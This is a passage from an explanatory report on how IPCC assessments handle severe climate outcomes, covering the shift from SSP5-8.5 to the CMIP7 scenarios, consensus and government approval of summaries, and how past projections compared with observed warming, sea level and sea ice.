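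The label "business as usual" probably comes from modellers' use of such scenarios as baselines. A baseline has no climate policy, so modellers can measure the effect of a policy against it. People can easily take "no climate policy" to mean "what happens if we carry on as we are", and then treat the scenario as a forecast. But governments have adopted climate policies and renewable energy has become cheap, so a scenario without either no longer describes the world we live in. In 2020 the climate scientists Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters complained in *Nature* that the "business as usual" story was misleading.

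Specialists made the same mistake. Jehn and colleagues justified their 700 ppm comparison partly by noting that six of nine high-end scenarios, most of them baselines, would pass that level by 2100. That doesn't imply a two-thirds probability, because the scenarios weren't chosen to represent the odds. Kemp and colleagues wrote that RCP8.5 most closely matched cumulative emissions to date, though they added that this might change. But Harvey reports that emissions have generally followed a middle-of-the-road path. Scenarios differ little in their early years, so a match to date is weak evidence about 2100.

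In its full AR6 report, Working Group I considered the likelihood of RCP8.5 and SSP5-8.5 low in light of recent developments in the energy sector, but gave no numerical probability. It kept using the scenarios because carbon-cycle feedbacks could still produce similar concentrations from lower emissions. The Summary for Policymakers included projections for SSP5-8.5 but left out this judgment, giving only its general statement of neutrality.

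This is the strongest point for critics who think the IPCC overstates the danger. The report left a finding about probability out of its summary, as it did with some severe outcomes, but this omission made the future look worse. The summary presented five scenarios side by side without indicating that the authors considered the highest-emissions one improbable.

### The scenarios for the next report

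The replacement scenarios come from Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*. CMIP7 is the seventh round of the international project in which modelling groups run the same experiments, and its results will feed into AR7. The seven scenarios are named for their emissions, from Very Low to High. Van Vuuren and colleagues judged the emissions in SSP5-8.5 "implausible" because of the falling cost of renewables, the emergence of climate policy and recent emission trends.

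They designed the High scenario to be "as high as plausible", by which they mean that it has a non-negligible chance of happening. In this scenario, governments abandon climate policies, countries stop cooperating and turn back to fossil fuels, and clean technology stalls. The world would burn much more fossil fuel than today's known reserves that are profitable to extract, but less than the estimated total in the ground. The scenario leaves out the economic damage from climate change, which might itself reduce emissions.

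In *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, Hausfather (2026) calculates that emissions in the High scenario reach 55 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year in 2100. Emissions from 2024 to 2100 total about 3,820 billion tonnes, half the total for SSP5-8.5 and three-quarters of the total for SSP3-7.0. Hausfather ran the old and new scenarios through the same simple climate model, tuned to AR6's estimate of climate sensitivity, so the warming figures are comparable.

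| Scenario | Used in | Central estimate for 2100 | 5–95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1FI | AR4 | 4.6°C | 3.5–6.1°C |
| RCP8.5 | AR5 | 4.9°C | 3.7–6.5°C |
| SSP5-8.5 | AR6 | 4.6°C | 3.5–6.2°C |
| High | Planned for AR7 | 3.3°C | 2.6–4.4°C |
| Medium (current policies continue) | Planned for AR7 | 2.9°C | 2.2–3.9°C |
| Very Low | Planned for AR7 | 1.6°C | 1.1–2.5°C |

Full climate models have only begun to run the new scenarios, so these figures may change. Hausfather attributes about 0.7°C of the 1.7°C gap between SSP5-8.5 and the Medium scenario to progress in reducing emissions. The rest of the gap exists because SSP5-8.5 was never likely.

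President Trump took the change as an admission that UN projections had been wrong (Hausfather, Peters and Forster, 2026, *On the death of RCP8.5*). But the emissions in SSP5-8.5 were assumed, not projected.

Van Vuuren and colleagues tried to prevent a repeat of the confusion by stating that High is not a "business-as-usual" scenario and that nobody should treat Medium as the most likely one. Pielke, a long-standing critic of RCP8.5, also describes High as exploratory. Van Vuuren and colleagues assign no probabilities, because methods for estimating them rest on judgments that many researchers don't share, but they expect the scenarios at either end to be less likely than those in the middle. In Harvey's article, Morris blames the misreading of RCP8.5 on the same reluctance to assign probabilities, which left users to judge the odds themselves.

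### Severe warming from moderate emissions

The chance of passing 4°C of warming by 2100 depends on how likely the world is to follow each emissions path and how likely warming is to pass 4°C on that path. Multiplying these two probabilities for each path and adding the results gives the overall chance. Published warming ranges supply only the second probability.

If the logarithm of warming follows a bell curve, Hausfather's ranges imply about an 80% chance of passing 4°C by 2100 under SSP5-8.5 and about a 14% chance under High. For Medium, Hausfather gives about 3% and the bell-curve method gives about 4%, so the method is reasonably accurate. Dropping SSP5-8.5 therefore removes most of the 4°C risk that AR6 readers would have seen in the report's highest scenario.

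Suppose, for illustration, that the world has a 90% chance of following Medium and a 10% chance of following something worse. If the worse path is SSP5-8.5, the total chance of passing 4°C is about 11%, and three-quarters of that comes from SSP5-8.5. If the worse path is High, the total falls to about 4%, and two-thirds of that comes from Medium, through moderate emissions combined with a strong climate response.

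In the new set of seven scenarios, the central warming estimates for the highest and lowest are 1.7°C apart. The 5–95% range for the Medium scenario alone is also 1.7°C wide, so uncertainty about how the climate responds to one emissions path is now as large as the difference between the highest and lowest paths. In the AR6 set, the central estimates ran from 1.5 to 4.7°C, so the choice of scenario made a much larger difference.

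In the 2022 dispute, Kemp and colleagues wrote that the world was on track for 2.1–3.9°C by 2100. Pielke objected that the figures came from a study with emissions data only up to 2015, and that newer estimates reached only 2.9°C. But 2.9°C was the top of a range of median estimates, which leaves out the possibility that the climate is more sensitive than expected. Pielke was right that the emissions data were old, but Hausfather's 2026 range for current policies, 2.2–3.9°C, has the same upper figure.

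Kemp and colleagues overstated the chance of high climate sensitivity. They gave an 18% chance that it exceeds 4.5°C, citing AR6. But AR6's likely range implies a chance of only up to about one in six that it exceeds even 4°C, so the chance of exceeding 4.5°C should be smaller.

Carbon feedbacks could raise the upper end of projected warming. Warming thaws frozen Arctic soils, which release carbon dioxide and methane, and droughts and fires release carbon from the Amazon. In AR6's main experiments, every model used the same carbon dioxide concentrations for a given scenario, so strong feedbacks in a model couldn't raise its concentrations. For CMIP7, Van Vuuren and colleagues ask modelling groups to supply emissions instead, where possible, and let each model calculate the concentrations. They expect this may widen the range of results. WCRP warns in its *cmip7 scenarios explainer* that warming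 under the High scenario could still exceed 4°C by 2100.

Lower emissions do make some dangers less likely, however. Kemp and colleagues cite simulations in which low clouds break up at very high carbon dioxide concentrations, adding about 8°C of warming. They wrote that the world could approach those concentrations by the end of the century, but a path with half the emissions of SSP5-8.5 makes that much less likely. AR6's warning of a sea-level rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 also assumed SSP5-8.5, so AR7 will need new calculations to estimate the rise under the High scenario.

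The risk also keeps growing after 2100 if emissions continue. Hausfather puts the chance of passing 4°C by 2150 at about 25% under the Medium scenario, up from 3% in 2100, and at about 60% under High. Harvey reports that High would reach RCP8.5's 5°C by 2150, but only about one in five of Hausfather's runs does. The new experiments partly address Kemp and colleagues' complaint that stopping at 2100 hides the worst outcomes. Van Vuuren and colleagues ask modellers to run every scenario to at least 2150, which many people born in the next few decades could live to see.

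## Accounts from inside the process: interviews, observation and government approval

To learn how IPCC authors decided what to write, researchers have interviewed them, watched their meetings and traced what happened to governments' comments on drafts. Counts of words and temperatures in the reports show only the result of those decisions.

Much of the interview evidence comes from one group of collaborators. Michael Oppenheimer, who had criticised AR4's sea-level figures in *Science*, worked with the historian Naomi Oreskes, the anthropologist Jessica O'Reilly and others on a 2013 paper and a 2019 book. O'Reilly then led the team that observed AR6's authors at work. Their findings agree, but agreement between independent groups would be stronger evidence.

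### Speaking with one voice

*Discerning Experts* (Oppenheimer, Oreskes and colleagues, 2019) uses interviews and the historical record to examine how scientists reached their judgments in official assessments of acid rain, ozone depletion and the West Antarctic ice sheet. The acid rain study covers a US government programme that ran from 1980 to 1991, the ozone study covers assessments from 1974 to 1990, and the ice-sheet study covers the period from 1981 to AR4 in 2007.

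*Scientists Have Been Underestimating the Pace of Climate Change*, published in Scientific American, reports finding no fraud or deliberate manipulation in the assessments, and no reason to doubt that they reflected what the experts thought. But it also reports that scientists tended to underestimate how severe a threat was and how fast it might develop. The article attributes this partly to "univocality", the felt need to speak with a single voice. Many scientists feared that officials would mistake open disagreement for ignorance and use it as an excuse to do nothing. Others thought that even willing governments would struggle to act on a divided message.

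In their example, most experts think the answer to a question lies between 1 and 10, and a few think it could be as high as 100. Everyone accepts that it could be between 1 and 10, but not everyone accepts that it could be 100, so the group reports 1 to 10 as its consensus and leaves out the higher estimates.

The group has made a logical error, because the minority never agreed that the answer is below 10. It could instead report the widest range that any credible member supports. AR6 did something similar for sea level by taking the outer limits of several sets of projections. If a few experts thought the answer could be 0.1, the group's procedure would also cut off the low end. It leads to understatement only where the disputed values are mostly high, as they are for sea-level rise.

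In the AR4 debate, nearly all the experts agreed that warming put the West Antarctic ice sheet at risk. Some thought the danger lay far in the future, some thought it might be closer, and some thought the data could not support any estimate for the near term. They could all accept that the ice sheet would probably disintegrate in the long run if it did not do so soon, so the report described a risk that was not imminent. Oppenheimer and his co-authors consider the report's estimates almost certainly too low.

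In *Assessing Assessments*, a summary of her research for a workshop of West Antarctic specialists, O'Reilly attributes the missing estimate to the make-up and group dynamics of the writing teams, the IPCC's habit of reorganising chapters between reports, its methods for calculating uncertainty, and the arrival of new data. Many of the people involved thought the AR4 authors had been brave to leave the ice sheets out, but others thought it was a serious error.

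Scientists also worry more about overestimating a threat than underestimating it, because many believe they would lose their credibility if they overestimated it but would suffer little if they underestimated it. They call a low estimate "conservative", although underestimating a danger such as an approaching hurricane is not cautious.

The wish for agreement can affect who takes part in an assessment. Organisers of some ozone assessments did not invite F. Sherwood Rowland, who had helped discover that industrial chlorine compounds threaten the ozone layer, because they feared his political statements would make the results look biased. He later shared a Nobel Prize for this work. Oppenheimer and his co-authors want assessors to stop treating consensus as a goal, and to record and explain their disagreements.

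Three cases cannot show how often assessments understate a threat, because that would take a sample chosen without regard to how the assessments turned out. In the acid rain case, the Reagan administration spent years citing scientific uncertainty as a reason not to limit emissions, so political pressure may explain the underestimate as much as the scientists' caution does. In the ice-sheet case, Oppenheimer was studying a decision that he had already criticised in public. The book's co-authors accept that they cannot assume every underestimate has the same causes.

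A group can agree unanimously that a claim deserves low confidence but belongs in the report because the stakes are high, so consensus does not always remove uncertain findings. Governments approved AR6's sentence about sea-level rise approaching 2 metres in this way.

### Erring on the side of least drama

In *Climate change prediction* (2013), Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues suggested a broader explanation, that scientists lean towards less alarming predictions. They called this "erring on the side of least drama". If they are right, scientists demand more evidence for dramatic conclusions than for undramatic ones.

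Brysse and colleagues attribute scientists' tendency to understate results mainly to the culture of science. Scientists prize restraint, detachment and scepticism, and an alarming result provokes an emotional response that feels unscientific to them. Statisticians conventionally take more care to avoid false alarms than to avoid missing real effects. Outside attacks also encourage understatement, because scientists whom opponents call alarmist have a reason to play down their next result. Brysse and colleagues suspect the tendency is stronger in groups than in individuals.

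They argue that politics cannot be the whole explanation, using the example of a dispute in which no industry had a stake. In the 1980s and 1990s many geologists resisted the idea that a meteorite had killed the dinosaurs. Dale Russell, a palaeontologist involved in the debate, thought that his colleagues preferred the least astonishing hypothesis. But the meteorite hypothesis was new as well as dramatic, and scientists resist new ideas of all kinds. Researchers would have to compare it with an equally new but undramatic claim to isolate the effect of drama.

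Between 2008 and 2011 Brysse and colleagues interviewed ozone scientists and ice-sheet researchers. Neil Harris, an ozone chemist who had contributed to the second and third IPCC reports, thought each had given too little emphasis to the more extreme possibilities. He cited the treatment of Ben Santer, a climate scientist whom industry groups vilified after he led the 1995 chapter that attributed warming to human activity. Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, said scientists' best guesses were often worse than the published projections. Brysse and colleagues do not say that he had worked on those projections. Several AR4 authors, including Susan Solomon, told the interviewers that leaving out the ice-sheet estimate had been the best judgment possible at the time.

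Brysse and colleagues also record predictions that turned out too high. In 1990, IPCC authors projected more warming and sea-level rise than occurred. In January 1992, NASA scientists found high levels of an ozone-destroying chemical over the Arctic, and the next month they warned that an ozone hole could open there that spring. No hole appeared, because the late winter was warmer than they expected and the cloud particles needed for the damaging reactions did not form.

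The *Washington Times* accused NASA of crying wolf, and a scientist at another US agency spoke of "Chicken Little research". A NASA spokesman said the agency would not issue another press release until it had a complete story. In 2011, after an unusually cold winter, an ozone hole did open over the Arctic. The episode is good evidence that scientists are criticized for false alarms, but also that they sometimes raise them.

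AR4 made a slightly stronger claim about hurricanes than a later expert review did. It rated an increase in intense storm activity as likely. In 2010, ten experts with a wide range of views reviewed the question and considered a substantial increase in the most intense storms only more likely than not.

Some climate scientists reject the idea that the reports lean one way. In February 2007, as governments approved the first part of AR4, contributors to RealClimate wrote that the process had plenty of safeguards against a slant in any direction, including the scientists present. They also saw a political benefit in government approval, because governments cannot easily dismiss a summary they have approved.

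### How governments approve the summary

Working Group I proposed a policy summary in 1989, and its first version went to a three-day meeting. According to *The Politics of Approval* (Hughes, 2024), delegates from 35 countries attended, along with environmental campaigners and representatives of the oil and coal industries. These observers could suggest wording in those early years. The 1990 meeting on the overall synthesis ended a day late, at four in the morning, with delegates shouting at one another.

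In *Inside the IPCC*, O'Reilly, Vardy and De Pryck (2024) describe how approval works now. Their team attended twelve AR6 author meetings, conducted more than 200 interviews and followed the approval sessions. The IPCC did not give them official access to the groups that drafted the chapters and summaries, although some groups let them in.

About fifty authors, staff and IPCC officials draft each summary, and governments comment on it twice before the approval session. At the session, the organisers project the text onto a large screen and delegates discuss every sentence, footnote and figure. The text is yellow while under discussion and green once approved. If delegates cannot agree, the chairs send the passage to a smaller group. A government that still objects can have its dissent recorded in a footnote, which participants dread because it makes the lack of consensus public.

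Delegates cannot add anything that the chapters do not assess, and the scientists decide whether a proposed change fits the evidence. Hughes notes that sentences can still become vaguer or disappear.

O'Reilly and her co-authors found that self-censorship was common among drafters before the approval session, with drafters tending to drop statements and figures that had drawn hostile comments. Fatigue also mattered during the session. "At 4 am you just say yes," one scientist told them. Another regretted moderating conclusions that the evidence supported. Only about forty governments took an active part, and the session on Working Group III's summary overran by more than 40 hours.

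Several disputes in AR6 concerned the 1.5°C target. In 2018 the IPCC had estimated that warming would probably reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052. For AR6, Working Group I put its central estimate in the early 2030s under nearly all scenarios, about ten years earlier than the 2018 estimate, mainly because of better methods. Canada called the finding significant. China and Saudi Arabia wanted the comparison with the earlier report removed, and it was removed from the text, although a table kept some of the dates. In the 2023 Synthesis Report the scientists tried to include the period 2030–2035. After further objections, those dates went into a footnote, and the main text gave only "the near term", which the IPCC defines as 2021–2040.

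In 2022 Working Group II wanted to describe the effects of overshoot, in which warming passes 1.5°C and later falls back. China objected that there was too little evidence and opposed singling out 1.5°C. After days of argument, the drafters added a caveat about the limited number of model studies and changed one sentence to refer to warming "e.g., above 1.5°C". But China failed to weaken the main statement, in which the IPCC expresses high confidence that overshoot would expose many human and natural systems to additional severe risks.

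Governments also influenced how the summary presented emissions scenarios. An Indian delegate complained that the scenarios sounded like policy advice, and the authors responded by adding a statement that the IPCC is neutral about the scenarios' assumptions.

A government's objection does not always succeed. Yeo reports in *Chinese government objected to scientists including carbon budget in IPCC Summary* that China wanted to leave the carbon budget (the amount of carbon dioxide that people can still emit before passing a given temperature) out of AR5's summary because it considered the figure too uncertain, but the budget stayed in.

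Governments have sometimes allowed broader coverage of severe outcomes. In 2007 they approved a sentence in AR4's Synthesis Report that described the response to climate change as "an iterative risk management process". Since risk depends on consequences as well as probability, that wording gave later authors a reason to cover improbable disasters. AR6's definition of low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes also became wider between the draft and the approved summary.

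### The burning embers diagram

Critics often cite the "burning embers" diagram as proof that governments censor the IPCC. The diagram, which first appeared in the 2001 report, has five columns, one for each reason for concern about climate change, including extreme weather and large-scale disruptions such as ice-sheet collapse. Each column shades from white through yellow to red as global temperature rises and the risk grows.

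For *The Colour of Risk* (2012), Mahony and Hulme interviewed 11 scientists who had worked on the "burning embers" diagram. The literature on impacts was sparse in 2001, so the scientists had to use personal judgment to decide where the colours should change. They considered a green zone but rejected it because green would have implied that some warming was safe.

For AR4, the scientists at first hesitated to reuse the 2001 approach. Late in the process, some of them decided to update the diagram and took it to Working Group II's approval session. Because the underlying chapter contained no version of it, governments could object on procedural grounds. Stephen Schneider, one of the chapter's lead scientists, said four countries dependent on fossil fuels had "accepted the text but refused the figure". Hot Topic's *Keep it subdued*, which relays a *New York Times* report, names them as the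 United States, China, Russia and Saudi Arabia. Schneider said they called the diagram too much of a "judgment", while Britain, Germany, Canada, New Zealand and small island states, among others, thought it essential. Five other IPCC authors confirmed his account.

Governments blocked the diagram, but they did not remove it from the report, because it had never been in the chapter. Mahony and Hulme also attribute its exclusion to the tight schedule and to objections within Working Group II's leadership. Some scientists thought the diagram was too subjective. Governments could not have raised the procedural objection if the authors had put the diagram in the chapter at the start.

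Fifteen of the report's authors published the updated diagram in a scientific journal in 2009. Its red zones began at lower temperatures than in 2001. Readers of AR4's summary had not seen this change in expert opinion in a diagram, although the text described the risks. The diagram returned in AR5, with purple added for the highest risks. The Topograph's *Red mist descending* (2014) reports that delegates negotiated over marking temperature thresholds such as 1.5°C on it. *Burning embers* (2020), by Zommers, Marbaix and Fischlin, calls the diagram an iconic product of the IPCC.

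### What happens to governments' comments

The famous disputes may not be typical. For *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports*, Crippa and Bayer (2026) collected all 4,954 government comments on the draft of Working Group III's 2022 summary, which covers ways to cut emissions. Research assistants compared the text before and after the review. About 31% of the comments they analysed led to a change, and about 8% led to a deletion. The assistants counted any change that addressed a comment, so some of these changes were small.

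Crippa and Bayer tested whether a country's comments fared better when the scientists responsible for the passage worked in that country. They compared comments on the same passage and allowed for general differences between countries, such as the quality of their experts. A comment was about 20 percentage points more likely to be accepted if about a third of the responsible scientists were academics from the commenting country than if none were. The effect on deletions was smaller and statistically weaker.

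Crippa and Bayer found no clear effect among authors who worked outside research, such as those in government ministries, so they doubt that governments put direct pressure on their own scientists. They think academics favour comments from home because this may help them get appointments or attract funding to their field. In a survey of 225 IPCC authors, 49% said they had faced, or heard colleagues describe, a conflict between protecting a report's integrity and promoting their own research.

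Their experiment did not support this explanation. They showed authors six invented draft statements with comments from either the author's own government or another one. Academics did not favour comments from their own government. Crippa and Bayer suggest that participants lacked the cover authors have in real reviews, where teams decide together and can appeal to the full report. That is possible, but they proposed it after seeing the result. The experiment also had only 167 participants, and it needed about 400 to detect a modest effect.

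For severe outcomes, the main limitation is that Crippa and Bayer did not record whether comments asked for stronger or weaker warnings, so an accepted comment could have pushed a summary either way. In an earlier paper, *Government Influence in Information Production in International Organizations* (2025), Bayer and Crippa found that governments comment most where their national interests are at stake. These include oil-dependent countries and countries highly vulnerable to climate change. Jamaica, St Kitts and Nevis, and St Lucia were among the active commenters, and St Lucia was unusually successful in getting its comments accepted despite having few or no scientists on the teams. Government influence is common, but nobody has shown that it makes the summaries milder overall.

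### Caution, missing evidence or political pressure

AR4's omission of an ice-sheet estimate is the best case for separating these explanations, because researchers have documented the decision from several sides. None of them attributes it to a government. Critics and defenders agree that the models lacked the processes behind fast ice loss, and Brysse and colleagues add that simpler estimates were only beginning to appear and had not been peer reviewed. Later reports are also consistent with limited research being the cause, since their figures covered more of the ice sheets' behaviour as research on it grew. The reports would probably not have changed so quickly if the omission had simply come from scientists' dislike of drama.

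The AR4 authors had options despite the missing evidence. In 2001 their predecessors knew less about the West Antarctic ice sheet, but still called a major loss of its ice very unlikely this century. According to Brysse and colleagues, the AR4 team considered printing several rough estimates with a discussion of their credibility, or describing its range as a probable lower bound, but did neither. Gaps in the literature are the best-supported reason why AR4 had no reliable number, but the authors' caution best explains why it did not give a rough one.

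The evidence that this caution favors less dramatic estimates is weaker. An author who leaves out every disputed estimate will understate a risk when the disputed estimates are high, even if the author has no aversion to dramatic findings. To distinguish general caution from that aversion, researchers would need to check whether IPCC authors are equally quick to leave out disputed estimates that are reassuring.

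Political pressure is the best-documented influence, but the records mostly concern subjects other than unlikely, severe outcomes. The most bitterly disputed deletion in AR6 was of a figure on investment in cutting emissions. The United States and China fought over it because it divided countries into developed and developing. In the documented disputes, governments mainly contested temperature targets, responsibility and money, or the prominence of a warning. The burning embers diagram is the clearest case in which governments kept a picture of severe risks out of a summary.

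Government pressure can also be hard to distinguish from authors' own caution, because authors try to guess what governments will accept. The IPCC releases its drafts and the comments on them, so researchers could check how much material on severe outcomes is cut before governments first see a draft and how much afterwards.

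## The forecast record: earlier projections against what happened

Scientists can now check IPCC projections against more than thirty years of measurements. The 1990 report's projections of global temperature were too high, and those since have been about right. Sea-level projections in the 2001 and 2007 reports were too low, and the models used for the 2007 report underestimated how fast Arctic summer sea ice was shrinking. These comparisons test central estimates and are much weaker evidence about rare outcomes.

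### Global temperature

A warming projection can be wrong because its emissions assumptions were wrong or because the climate responds differently from the model. To separate these errors, *Evaluating the performance of past climate model projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) tested 17 projections from 1970 to 2007 in two ways. It compared projected and observed warming year by year, then compared the warming per unit of forcing, which is the extra heating from greenhouse gases and other influences. Because temperature rises roughly in proportion to forcing, a good model passes the second test even if its emissions assumptions were wrong.

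Ten projections matched the observations on the first test, four were too warm and three were too cool, according to *Simply put* (2023), a blog post on the paper. Hausfather and colleagues found that 14 matched on the second test. The set includes projections from the first four IPCC reports and older work by individual research groups, so the results do not measure the accuracy of IPCC projections alone.

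The 1990 report was one of those that projected more warming than occurred. It put the growth in forcing between 1990 and 2017 at 1.6 watts per square metre, but the actual growth was about 1.1. The difference arose mainly because the report overestimated greenhouse gas concentrations. *Chapter 1* of the IPCC's AR6 Working Group I report finds that the projected warming agrees with observations once the comparison accounts for the forcing error. It also notes that projections can match observations by chance, for example when too low a climate sensitivity offsets too strong a forcing. It gives medium confidence to the finding that past temperature projections were consistent with later observations.

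Most of the observed figures below come from *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026), an annual update of AR6's measurements.

| Report | Projected | Observed | Position in the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | About 1.8°C above 1850–1900 by 2030 (roughly 1.3–2.7°C) | Human-caused warming of 1.37°C in 2025, on course for 1.5°C around 2030 | Lower part |
| AR5 (2013) | 0.3–0.7°C above 1986–2005, averaged over 2016–2035 | At most about 0.65°C, averaged over 2016–2025 | Upper part |
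| AR6 (2021) | 0.16–0.36°C per decade from 2001–2020 to 2021–2040, on a medium emissions path | 0.32°C between 2006–2015 and 2016–2025 | Upper part |

The AR5 projection period has ten years left. In 2023 the blog post *Comparing climate predictions with subsequent observations* judged the projection reasonable but a little cautious at the lower end. If warming continues at the 0.27°C per decade that Forster and colleagues attribute to human activity, the 2016–2035 average will be about 0.8°C above AR5's 1986–2005 baseline. Newer datasets make that baseline somewhat warmer, which lowers the figure, but the result will probably still be close to the top of the projected range or above it. AR5 called the range only "likely", so a narrow miss would not be surprising.

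Judgments of the same models can also depend on the period compared. Between 1998 and 2012 the surface warmed more slowly than most AR5 models had simulated, and many people concluded that the models exaggerated warming. Part of the gap came from measurement errors as buoys replaced ships, and part from natural variation. In December 2025 Hausfather repeated the comparison in an article republished as Skeptical Science's *Comparing climate models with observations*. Over the latest 15 years the world had warmed by about 0.4°C per decade, faster than the models had simulated, and the gap was larger than in 2012.

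Hausfather thinks natural variation probably also explains part of the recent surge, because the period began with a cooling La Niña and ended soon after a warming El Niño. Since 1970, AR4's models have matched observed warming almost exactly, while AR5's have warmed about 10% too fast.

### Sea level

In 2025 Torbjörn Törnqvist and colleagues published the longest test so far of an IPCC sea-level projection. The 1996 report's central estimate was a rise of almost 8 cm over the next 30 years, and the sea rose 9 cm, according to Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on*.

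The 1996 projection of total sea-level rise was only about 1 cm too low, but its estimate of the ice sheets' contribution was more than 2 cm too low. Its estimates of the other contributions must therefore together have been more than 1 cm too high. At the time, scientists knew little about how warm ocean water could destabilise Antarctic ice from below, and Greenland's ice has also flowed into the sea faster than they expected.

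"Spot on" may also be a little generous. In Forster and colleagues' satellite record, the sea rose by an average of 3.4 mm a year between 1993 and 2025, or about 10 cm over 30 years. The two calculations don't contradict each other, because they cover different years and the rise is speeding up. But the shortfall could be closer to 2 cm than 1 cm.

The projections in the next two reports were less accurate. In 2001 the IPCC projected that sea level would rise by less than 2 mm a year, but Rahmstorf and colleagues (2007), whose work Brysse and colleagues summarise, measured 3.3 mm a year between 1993 and 2006. Scientists have since revised the satellite data, and Forster and colleagues' figures imply about 3.0 mm a year for the same period. The rise still exceeded the projection, but by less than it appeared to in 2007.

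Rahmstorf, Foster and Cazenave found in *Comparing climate projections to observations up to 2011* (2012) that temperature had followed the best estimates in the 2001 and 2007 reports, while sea level had risen faster than projected. Sea level rose about 60% faster than the central projections, according to Skeptical Science's *Rahmstorf et al. Validate IPCC Temperature Projections, Find Sea Level Rise Underestimated*. Rahmstorf and his co-authors suggested that projections for the rest of the century might also be too low. That was a fair inference about AR4, which had assumed a fixed rate of fast ice flow, but AR5 changed the method a year later.

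AR5's sea-level projections have held up better. *A comparison between regional sea-level projections and observations* (Camargo, 2026) tested them region by region. After filtering out natural swings such as El Niño, the study found agreement within the 90% interval over 96% of the ocean area it examined. For 2007–2022, AR5 projected a global rise of 4.0 mm a year, slightly more than the 3.7 mm a year that satellites recorded.

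AR5 projected total sea level rise more accurately than its parts, as the 1996 report did, but this time the errors in the parts were in the opposite direction. AR5 projected that water and ice moving off the land would add 2.3 mm a year, and the observed figure was 1.8 mm. It projected 1.6 mm a year from expanding seawater, and the estimate from observations was 0.7 mm. However, the two observed parts add up to 2.5 mm a year, while satellites measured a total of 3.7 mm. Until researchers can explain this gap, it is unclear how much of the mismatch between projections and observations comes from errors in the projections and how much from errors in the measurements.

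AR6's sea-level projections start in 2020, which is too recent for a meaningful test.

### Arctic sea ice

Arctic summer sea ice shrank to a record low in September 2007. *The Copenhagen Diagnosis*, a 2009 report by an international group of scientists, reported that the ice had retreated much faster than in any of the models assessed for AR4. Ice cover was greater in the following summers but stayed near or below the long-term downward trend, and it fell to another record low in 2012. The IPCC's 2019 ocean report estimated that September ice had declined by 12.8% (±2.3 points) per decade since 1979.

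Summer ice varies a great deal from year to year, and the 2009 comparison came soon after an exceptional year, so it probably exaggerates the models' error. But the second record low makes it hard to attribute the whole error to one unusual summer. These comparisons stop at 2012 and don't show how well the newer models used for AR5 and AR6 have performed.

Brysse and colleagues suspect that scientists lean towards undramatic predictions, and they cite the sea ice and sea-level results as part of that pattern. They list several evaluations that found IPCC projections accurate or too low, including one that found rainfall in already wet regions had increased faster than scientists predicted. But the evaluations overlap. Brysse and colleagues note that *The Copenhagen Diagnosis* drew on much of the same data as Rahmstorf's group, and they do not treat the two as independent. Several studies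 of one sea-level record are closer to one piece of evidence than to several.

*The Copenhagen Diagnosis* listed carbon dioxide emissions among the things turning out worse than expected, because emissions had followed the high-end scenarios in the years before the 2008 financial crisis. They have since followed a path in the middle of the scenarios.

### Projections that were too severe

In a 2008 review of the first four reports, Pielke found that the sea had risen less than the 1990 report's central projection, and that later reports were not obviously better than earlier ones at predicting the climate.

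The models for AR6 had a larger error. Some were so sensitive to carbon dioxide that the average of the whole set warmed about 23% faster than the real world after 1970. AR6 did not use that average, and its assessed warming was close to that of AR5's models. Projections taken straight from the model archive will therefore be hotter than the IPCC's own.

Critics of climate models often point to the air above the tropics. In *Tropical Tropospheric Temperature Trends, 1979-2025*, Roy Spencer, a climatologist who has long argued that models warm too much, compares 39 models with weather balloons, satellites and reanalyses (records that combine many kinds of measurement). He reports that every model warmed faster than all three types of record. In April 2026, climate scientists writing on RealClimate's *Model-Obs Comparisons* page accused him of poor practice in such comparisons. In their own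 charts, RealClimate's *Model-Observation Comparisons*, they adjust satellite readings for changes in the stratosphere and show separately the models whose response to carbon dioxide falls within AR6's likely range.

If Spencer is right about the tropics, the models have a fault that matters for rainfall and clouds. But the result concerns one layer of the atmosphere in one region, so it doesn't show that the IPCC's projections of surface warming, which have a good record, were too high.

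### Why the record reveals little about tails

Suppose the IPCC had published 20 independent projections, each with an upper bound that the outcome had a 5% chance of exceeding. The chance that no outcome exceeded its bound would be 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If the IPCC had understated the danger and the true chance was 10% each time, the chance that no outcome exceeded its bound would still be 0.9²⁰, or about 12%.

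A record with no misses is therefore only three times as likely when the bounds are sound as when the real risk is twice as high. Someone who initially thought the two possibilities equally likely should now favor sound bounds by three to one, which is far from proof. To have an 80% chance of detecting the doubled risk, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, researchers would need roughly 150 independent projections. Rarer outcomes are even harder to test. With a true chance of 1%, 20 projections would produce no cases 82% of the time, and with a true chance of 3%, 54% of the time.

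The IPCC's "likely" ranges are easier to test than its claims about severe outcomes. If a sixth of the probability lies above each range, about three outcomes in 20 should land there, and the chance that none do is under 3%. A record of 20 outcomes could show that the ranges were badly wrong, but it would test only moderately unlikely outcomes, not severe ones.

This arithmetic overstates how much the real record can show, because climate projections are not independent. Successive reports use related models, and scientists test them on overlapping decades of one planet's history. In the extreme case, where all 20 outcomes fall within their bounds or all fall outside, they amount to one test. The chance of a record with no misses would then be 95% if the bounds were sound and 90% if the risk of a miss was double, so such a record would be very weak evidence that the bounds were sound.

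Critics can also conclude less from a failed projection when the tests are not independent. Hausfather found that warming trends starting after about 2002–2004 lie above the range of AR4's models, and that the trend over the past 18 years lies above the 95th percentile of AR5's. The same few hot years produced both results, so they are not two independent failures. Hausfather also tested every starting year from 1970 to 2011, and with that many overlapping tests, the probability that at least one trend exceeds the range by chance is more than 5%.

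A longer record would help only with outcomes that could already have happened, which excludes many of the severe ones. AR6's highest sea-level figures are for 2100 and later, and a very high climate sensitivity would not show its full effect for centuries. If nearly all the risk of an ice-sheet collapse lies above 2°C of warming, then the absence of a collapse at 1.4°C is expected, whether the chance of one by 2100 is 1% or 30%.

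Measurements of the processes that would cause an extreme outcome can still provide indirect evidence about it. The 1996 report's projection of total sea-level rise was close to what happened, but a check of the total alone would have missed the report's biggest known error, which was in the ice sheets, the component that matters most for extreme rise.

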